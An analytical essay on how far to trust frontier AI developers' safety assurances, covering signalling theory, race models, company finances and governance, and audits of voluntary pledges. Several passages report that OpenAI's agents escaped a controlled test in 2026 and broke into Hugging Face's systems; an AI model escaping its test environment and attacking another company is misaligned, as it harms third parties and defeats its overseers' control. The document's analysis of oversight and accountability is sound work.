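# Whether to trust frontier AI developers' assurances of safety

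## What a safety assurance is and what makes one believable

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best available. It sorts the dangers into four types: misuse of a model (for a cyberattack, say), unintended model behavior, theft of a model or its users' data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

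Hardly anyone outside these companies can inspect the models closely, so the public and governments rely largely on the companies to tell them what the dangers are and what the companies are doing to limit them. A safety assurance is a developer's statement to others that its models or conduct are safe or will stay safe, made with the expectation that they will believe it.

Developers give safety assurances in several kinds of document. A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that no law requires and that carries no penalty of its own for breaking it. Groups of developers signed such pledges in 2023 and 2024. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is published alongside a new model and reports the developer's tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. An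 incident report gives the developer's account of something that went wrong. A single document can contain several kinds of statement that need different evidence. For example, a safety framework may include both a promise about next year and a claim about a model already on sale.

### Promises, claims and accounts

Some assurances are promises about future conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers. One criterion covered plans for "assurance processes", the measures that should keep a very capable model under its developer's control. OpenAI and Anthropic each said they intended to develop such measures but didn't explain how, and each scored 25% on that criterion.

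Until a promise like that comes due, the only evidence that the developer will keep it is preparation: money set aside, staff hired, computing power assigned, and a named person with the authority to stop a release. Nearly all of this evidence is in the developer's own budgets and minutes, which it does not have to publish. Later, the developer's conduct is also evidence, if the promise was definite enough for anyone to tell whether the developer kept it. These two promises were not very definite, and the reviewers could not tell from the frameworks whether the measures had to be in place before a model came near a critical level of capability.

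A claim about a present model or safeguard, by contrast, is already true or false when the developer makes it. According to the same review, OpenAI lists conditions that its control measures should secure, including that "the model is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously". If OpenAI says that of a particular model, someone with the right access could start testing the claim immediately. They would need the model itself, including versions that only the company's staff use and versions without the safeguards, and records of what the developer's testers tried, how hard they pushed and what they left out. Outsiders can experiment with the released product, but only the developer has the rest. None of the twelve companies gave evidence that its control measures met its own thresholds, and the reviewers thought OpenAI's conditions worked more as goals for behaviour than as measurable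 thresholds.

Business customers are not much better placed. A bank that builds a product on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Frontier developers do not currently supply safety cases, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

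Developers also give accounts of past events. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. OpenAI holds the logs of what the agents did and the messages among its staff, but the company they hacked has its own records. An account of an attack is easier to check than most promises or claims because a second party can contradict it. No outside party has such records when an accident stays inside the developer's own network. Neither company knew at first what had happened, so even an honest statement from OpenAI in those first days could have been wrong.

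### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other cannot see. A used-car seller, for example, may know about a gearbox fault that the buyer cannot detect. The gap is wide in frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments rest on public information and public products. Such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds in other settings, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. Outsiders sometimes get deeper access, but typically under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and the developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what is published afterwards.

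A developer can withhold details in good faith. A full description of a safeguard would help people get round it, and AI companies have trade secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of the relevant details are "legitimately confidential" and would need experts to interpret them anyway. They therefore think more publication would not be enough, and ask for auditors with confidential access.

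They grade such checks in four levels, partly by how far the auditor still has to take the company's word. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They say the upper two levels are not yet feasible and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. By this scale, no outside check of a frontier developer could rule out such deception as of January 2026. Several of the authors work at organisations that test frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, and stand to gain from demand for audits, though the scale gives their existing work a low rating.

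### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitments

Outsiders who cannot see the evidence behind a safety assurance can only draw inferences from the fact that the company gave it. How much they can infer depends on what the company had to give up to do so. Cheap talk is a statement that requires the speaker to give up almost nothing, whether or not it is true. Henderson's *There's nothing wrong with signaling* gives the example of tweeting about a political issue. Anyone can write a couple of sentences, so the tweet is weak evidence of the writer's commitment.

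A line on a company website about taking safety seriously is cheap talk in this sense. It may well be sincere, but a careless company has good reason to publish the same line, since customers, recruits and regulators all respond to it, and looking more reckless than its rivals would hurt it in a race with them. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* describes the same problem in disputes generally, where weak actors have an incentive to pass for strong ones, so nobody can take a show of strength at face value.

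A developer can give evidence of care through a costly signal, which is an act that a careless company would find too expensive to imitate. How much the act costs matters less than whether a careless company would also do it. Spending heavily to make a model follow instructions more reliably may be worthwhile, but a careless rival would do it too, because obedient models sell. A careless company would be much less likely to hold back a finished and profitable model for months after a bad test result, or to give an outside evaluator the right to publish whatever it finds, so these acts are stronger evidence of care.

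*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends costly signals to governments as a tool of technology policy but also notes their drawbacks. Openness can conflict with privacy and security, and audiences sometimes misread a signal. Costly signals also burden honest companies. Some careful company will decide that it cannot accept the delay or exposure, so the absence of a signal is weaker evidence than its presence.

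A costly signal is evidence of what a company is like now, but companies change: chief executives leave, investors lose patience, a rival releases something better. A credible commitment guards against such changes because the company has arranged to lose more by breaking its promise later than by keeping it. It might sign a contract with a penalty, or give a veto over releases to people whom the management cannot dismiss. A law with fines has the same effect from outside. A voluntary commitment has no penalty of its own, so it depends on the company's concern for its reputation, which is a deterrent only if outsiders can find out that the company broke its word.

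### An illustration with numbers

An example with invented figures shows how far an assurance should move a reader's opinion. Suppose there are 100 companies, 50 careful and 50 careless, and the reader cannot tell which are which. All 50 careful companies issue a safety assurance, and so do 45 of the careless ones. Of the 95 companies that issue an assurance, 50 are careful, so hearing one raises the reader's estimate that a company is careful from 50% to about 53%, even though every careful company told the truth.

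Now suppose 60% of careful companies take some expensive step, but only 10% of careless ones do. With 50 companies of each kind, 30 careful ones and 5 careless ones take it. A company that takes the step therefore has a 30/35 chance of being careful, or about 86%.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × (how often careful companies do this ÷ how often careless companies do this)

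The ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, for the assurance and 0.6 ÷ 0.1, or 6, for the expensive step. These ratios apply whatever the reader believed beforehand. A suspicious reader who starts at 20% would move to about 22% after the assurance, or to 60% after the expensive step.

A company that does not take the step may still be careful. Twenty careful companies and 45 careless ones do not take it, so the reader's estimate that such a company is careful falls to about 31%. The 86% estimate for a company that does take the step depends on careless companies continuing to find it expensive. If it becomes cheap or fashionable and half of them take it too, seeing a company take it raises the estimate only to about 55%. Repeating an assurance also adds little. Ten assurances would raise the estimate from 50% to about 74% if each were independent evidence, but a careless company willing to give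 the first will usually give the other nine.

Nobody has measured these rates for real developers. But when a developer does something, an observer can ask how likely a careless company would have been to do the same.

### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Surveys find little trust in AI companies, at least in the United States. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Two per cent had a great deal, 6% quite a bit, 25% some, 38% not too much and 21% none, with a margin of error of ±1.6 points. The question covers any company that uses AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of their bank or employer.

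A larger survey, commissioned by Anthropic, measured trust in AI companies specifically. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%. Anthropic published a result that is awkward for an AI company, which makes the survey more credible, but the result also supports its proposal for mandatory independent testing. The Straits Times reported that 73% of 1,277 US adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. That poll closed on 20 September 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed its agents' hack.

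These numbers don't show whether the companies deserve trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, then President of the British Academy, complains in her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* that public debate dwells on whom people trust and neglects who is trustworthy. Pollsters can ask people whom they trust, but trustworthiness is much harder to establish because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. People also misjudge it in both directions: savers handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents refused the MMR vaccine in the mistaken belief that it was riskier than measles.

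In O'Neill's account, attitudes can be independent of the evidence. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a second publication from the same Pew survey, appears to give an example. The share of adults with little or no confidence in US companies on AI was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Both groups were judging the same companies, so these shifts probably have more to do with politics than with any company's safety record.

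O'Neill's aim is for people to place trust in the trustworthy and refuse it to the untrustworthy, and more trust across the board would not serve that aim. People usually need to judge a particular claim or commitment rather than a whole company or industry, and O'Neill says they want evidence about honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. How much each matters depends on the kind of assurance. Reliability and motivation matter most when a developer makes a promise about next year. For a claim about a model, competence matters as much as honesty, since a developer can sincerely believe the result of a test that it ran badly.

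When a matter is too technical for people to judge directly, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as audits, professional qualifications and declarations of interest. O'Neill points out that polls generally recorded falling trust over twenty or thirty years in which accountability systems became more elaborate. She suspects this was partly because ordinary people could not use what the systems produced. Frontier AI looks like a hard case of that problem. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults in June 2026. When asked whether they would sooner trust the US government or Anthropic to determine whether a model was safe, 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Of O'Neill's four, motivation is probably the one such people can judge with the least help from the developer, because much about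 a company's sales, investors and rivals is public.

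## How competition and money act on safety promises

A developer can make a safety promise sincerely and still face heavy pressure to break it, because a careful company may lose the market to a careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of that pressure.

### A model of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. Its only choice is its level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score wins, where

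score = c − s

Precautions slow a team down, so a weak but reckless team can beat a strong and careful one. The winner's AI then either succeeds or causes a disaster, and the losers' precautions don't change the odds.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety, because differences in capability usually decide the race.

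Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Suppose they all choose the same s, and one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning, instead of watching an equally safe rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × se/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its win would now be more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

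s = µ/(en)

or at total safety if that figure is 1 or more. Extra teams lower s because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own win dangerous. Enmity lowers s because losing to a rival hurts more.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', strong teams can take precautions while weak ones gamble. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team and e = 1. The second team can overtake if its safety is slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's, and it will want to unless the leader's safety is already so low that undercutting it isn't worth the danger. The leader reaches that point when its safety equals its lead divided by e, which is 0.2 here, so it wins with an 80% chance of causing a disaster. A lead of 0.8 would reduce the chance to 20%.

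With µ = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all tend to raise the risk, with some exceptions. At the lower enmity, the risk is slightly lower when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. Extra teams can also lower the risk. With µ = 5, e = 0.5 and private information, it is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

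None of these teams is indifferent to disaster. Each of them counts it as the worst possible outcome, and they still run large risks.

### Why companies might cooperate, and why they might not

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, examined how companies could avoid such a race. Companies ordinarily make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, victims sue, and regulators impose rules. They think all of these pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is. Many victims of an accident would never have bought the product, and the damage could exceed what the company or its insurer could pay. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of a technology that its own makers find hard to measure.

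Competition weakens these incentives further. A company that cuts its safety spending to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut as well. They end up roughly where they started, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because the companies would all be better off if none of them made these cuts, but each expects to gain by making them. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but according to the paper, they don't race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market forces have made safety failures expensive for the company responsible.

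Cooperation here means that companies keep investing an acceptable amount in safety while competing on everything else. They are more likely to do this if they trust one another and all gain a lot from cooperating. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only careful one, if a company that underinvests in safety gains little, and if all of them suffer badly when they all underinvest.

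Both arguments assume that precautions take time and that speed is valuable, but neither assumption always holds. Customers want obedient models, so some safety work pays for itself, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers. They present their analysis as a pessimistic case in which whoever is first has at least a moderate advantage. They also assume that only profit motivates companies, though they don't believe this.

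The two differ most in whether the race ends. In the Armstrong model, it ends when one team wins, whereas Askell and colleagues allow for an endless race in which companies keep spending to stay ahead. The market of 2026 looks more like the endless kind. OpenAI was first to reach a mass audience, with ChatGPT in 2022, but spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding tools. Being first didn't secure a permanent lead, so the Armstrong model probably overstates the reward for haste. But an endless race also has a drawback, because the temptation to cut corners returns with every new AI model.

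### A two-company example

A smaller example with invented numbers makes the pressure on a safety promise easier to see. Two companies compete for a market worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a fast company beats a careful one 80% of the time. An accident follows 2% of wins by a careful company and 10% of wins by a fast one. Each accident costs the winner 60 and people outside both companies 1,000.

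A careful win is therefore worth 100 − 0.02 × 60 = 98.8 to the winner, and a fast win is worth 100 − 0.10 × 60 = 94. Multiplying by the chance of winning gives each company's expected payoff:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 49.4 | 19.8 |
| Company is fast | 75.2 | 47 |

Each company does better by choosing speed, whatever its rival does, so both choose it. Each then gets 47 instead of 49.4, and the expected harm to outsiders rises from 20 to 100.

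A pact to be careful would therefore be worth only 2.4 to each company, although it would spare outsiders a loss of 80. It would also be fragile, because a company that broke its promise while the other kept its own would gain 25.8. A company that kept its promise while the other broke it would give up 27.2 by doing so. A fine of 28 for breaking the promise would be enough to make both companies keep it, but embarrassment equivalent to a fine of 5 would not. Some developers' safety frameworks already allow for this problem, with clauses that loosen a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without one.

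The result hardly depends on the 80% figure. With the other numbers unchanged, speed is the better strategy whenever a fast company's chance of beating a careful one is above about 53%.

It depends much more on who pays for the accident. If the winner had to bear the outside harm as well, an accident would cost it 1,060, a careful win would be worth 78.8 and a fast win would be worth −6. Being careful would then be worth more than being fast, whether the rival is careful (39.4 versus −4.8) or fast (15.8 versus −3). Care becomes the best reply to a careful rival once the winner bears about 37% of the outside harm, and to a fast rival once it bears about 59%. Between those two figures, each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to be careful.

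### The money at stake

Anthropic's finances are now fairly well documented, because a company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus with audited annual accounts. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, when the company made an operating loss of $8.06 billion. The 2026 figures are interim, and interim figures are normally unaudited. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). After a profitable second quarter, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial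 public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record.

OpenAI is still private, and the figures below come from its own statements or from unnamed sources, with no published audit. Its annualised revenue stood at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below an internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal story. OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so the figure isn't money received over a year. Its actual revenue for the third quarter was about $10 billion, with an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to a Reuters report cited in Dagens PS's *Open AI missar målen*.

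OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Fortune in September that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", and the IPO window has moved to 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Greg Brockman, the company's president, has since said he feels "extremely good about the business", but he named no date in the remarks quoted by Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*.

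Both companies have committed to pay suppliers far more than they earn. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. A company still has to pay these bills while it holds back a model for more tests. A weak release also hurts sales. OpenAI's sales jumped after it launched GPT-6 in September and then stalled, largely because of the weak debut of GPT-6.2, according to the Journal's sources. A company that needs investors next year will find it hard to hold back a model that might restart its growth.

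Anthropic, at least, can afford to wait longer than it used to. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, up from about $20 billion at the end of 2025, and expected roughly $79 billion more from its IPO. Together these would cover its commitments for the next 12 months about three times over. On the day of the IPO, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to have confidence in its systems, adding "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The company has the cash to keep that promise, but a delay would still be expensive, and the statement doesn't bind it.

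Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that using AI to speed up its own research might make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

### What rewards a careful company

Business customers are the most promising counterweight. They provide most of Anthropic's revenue and now most of OpenAI's, up from about 30% earlier. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. These customers also have some power because they can leave. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two of them accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many large clients have no long-term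 contract. After a serious accident, they could switch to a competitor within weeks.

But a customer mainly pays for protection from harm to itself. A bank will notice if an agent corrupts its accounts, but it has much less reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital. Customers also see little of what they are buying. Sachin Panicker of Fulcrum Digital, which builds products on other companies' models, told Business Standard that businesses should set up their own independent oversight and not rely entirely on the supplier's safety claims.

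Reputation may matter less than one would hope. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's annualised revenue still grew by 70% over the previous quarter in the quarter that began that month, according to the figures Ryan gives. Its growth did stop with the disappointing GPT-6.2, which suggests that customers punished OpenAI more for that release than for the break-in. The comparison is crude because the successful launch of GPT-6 fell in the same quarter as the break-in's aftermath, and sales might have grown even faster without the break-in.

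Liability law comes closest to the change that made care profitable in the two-company example, because it makes companies pay for the harm they cause others. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. But a court can't collect more than a company has. In the example, a winner that could pay no more than 400 would still choose speed, even if the courts worked perfectly. Liability therefore works better for moderate, traceable accidents than for the disasters that developers themselves describe as the gravest risks.

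Skilled researchers are scarce, and a developer that looks reckless may lose them. Askell and colleagues note that technology workers had already shown how much they care about the effects of what they build. OpenAI lost a group of researchers who founded Anthropic in 2021, but their departure also added a well-funded team to the race, which raises the risk in most versions of the Armstrong model. Staff also have financial interests, so an employee who thinks a launch should wait may lose money by saying so. Anthropic's employees below founder level could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest.

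### Who controls the companies

Both companies have unusual structures that are supposed to keep investors from overriding the mission. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit's board in control. The board's duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity, so on paper it could sacrifice any amount of profit for safety.

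On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving few details. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. The crisis also put in doubt a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, from which many employees stood to gain. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

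There is little evidence that money prevailed over safety in this episode. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and according to OpenAI's summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety. The episode still bears on how much a board can achieve with its formal powers. The directors had an undisputed legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not sustain the dismissal because the staff and the main investor could rebuild the business elsewhere. A board that tried to stop a lucrative model would face the same threat, though it might be able to explain its decision better.

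In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also secured a condition that the nonprofit's safety committee could halt a release. But the restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns, which corresponds to a bigger prize in the two-company example.

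Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote either group. Anthropic has said it needs to concentrate control this way to reduce AI's risks, Daily Sabah reports.

The arrangement protects quite well against pressure from impatient investors, who can sell their shares but can't replace the board if the founders and the Trust want to delay a model. Pressure remains from computing bills, rivals, and customers who may switch to a better model. The structure also protects a founder who chooses speed, because only the Trust's directors could then block a release. Outsiders have no record from which to judge whether those directors would block one the founders wanted.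 The legal duty to balance profit with public benefit is little help to the public, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

Developers also warn that AI is dangerous, and critics suspect that these warnings serve their business. If the public believes AI is extremely dangerous, governments may impose rules that established companies can afford to follow but newcomers can't. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, as saying that governments should not let the companies form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of calls for a slowdown "very suspicious". Those calls came as Chinese companies were undercutting American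 ones with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

Both critics think the companies have real concerns about safety. Von Thun says many of their views on it are "very genuinely held", and Loke thinks they have commercial worries as well. Amodei's record supports this view, since he co-wrote a 2016 paper on accidents in AI systems, five years before he helped to found Anthropic and long before cheap Chinese models threatened anyone's sales. People with nothing to sell also warn of the danger. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that people can stop open-weight models from refusing harmful requests, and that she thinks the resulting risks outweigh the benefits to research.

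Actions that look hypocritical don't show whether a company is sincere. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and later that month Anthropic launched a new model, Opus 5.5. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals might do this, and so might one that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down but expected to get 19.8 if it slowed down alone.

The policies a company asks for are more informative. OpenAI reportedly supports a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. That may be good policy, but it hinders OpenAI's competitors and places no burden on OpenAI, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence of sincerity. The mandatory independent testing that Anthropic favours would apply to Anthropic's own models and could delay them. Anthropic's support is still ambiguous evidence, since a company with more than $100 billion in the bank can pay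 for tests much more easily than a start-up can.

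## The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024 and how well they were kept

Developers' joint safety promises are easier to compare than most, because many companies signed the same text. The first large set came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

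### What the companies promised the White House

The 16 companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means having staff and outside experts attack them to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by outsiders or staff
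4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them
6. publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses
7. do research on risks to society and "empower" their trust and safety teams
8. develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and help workers and citizens to adapt to it

The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have released its next model without promising anything about it. The September text closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

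Neither text included a procedure for checking whether the companies kept their pledges. Only the sixth commitment required the companies to tell the public much, and the White House set up no system to monitor the others.

### Scoring the signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside whether the companies had kept their promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They searched for anything the companies had published about their own conduct up to 31 December 2024, partly by hand and partly with an AI search tool. A company got one point for an indicator if its documents contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of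 company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each got 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, whereas the others had signed at least 15 months before it. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

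The averages for the eight commitments ranged widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top figure is inflated because half of the companies received full points even though they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Without those 32 points, the overall average would be 50%.

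The bottom row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. Its abstract gives an average of 17% for weight security, with 11 companies, including Palantir, scoring zero. But the detailed score table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 22.9% and leaves ten companies on zero. The main text combines the 22.9% with the 11 zeros. The discrepancy hardly affects the overall average, which would be 52.7% if Palantir scored zero for weight security. On either count, most signatories had published no adequate evidence that they were protecting their weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two points out of three.

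Some individual promises scored even lower. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

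### Disclosure and conduct

The rubric measures what companies disclosed, because outsiders can see little else, and this can make a company look worse or better than it is. A company that guarded its weights perfectly but published nothing about it would score zero for weight security, while one that published a good description of safeguards it seldom used could get full marks.

Companies look worse in the scoring if they did the work privately. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the commitments did not require publication, that publishing security details can help thieves, and that a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. The low score for weight security is therefore poor evidence that the weights are badly protected. Still, each of the three points for weight security was earned by at least one company, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

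The scores make companies look better than they are when their documents describe good intentions or the bare minimum. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside tests, so evidence of bad conduct could not lower a score. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something else that undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes some child abuse impossible to detect. An afternoon of red-teaming can also earn the same single point as six months of it.

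Public reporting is the exception, because publishing is itself what the companies promised to do. A score of zero on it almost shows that a company broke its promise, though the pledge's wording is vague and the search may have missed documents. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had strong commercial reasons to do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) adequately reported the results of safety evaluations.

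Even a perfect score would not show that the pledge had changed a company's behavior, because the company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first signatories' higher scores reflect business practices that already suited the commitments. They recommend that future pledges set a specific goal, specify what evidence would show that a company had met it, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

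Some companies have judged their own compliance more generously than the researchers did. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws, without saying whether it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic has a page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Wang and colleagues recommend this practice to other companies, though the page doesn't prove that the actions were sufficient.

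### The Seoul commitments

At the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The follow-up summit in Seoul produced a more demanding document, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which the UK and South Korea issued jointly on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed it at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more joined later.

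Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them. It had to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. It promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. It also promised to publish a safety framework setting all this out by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

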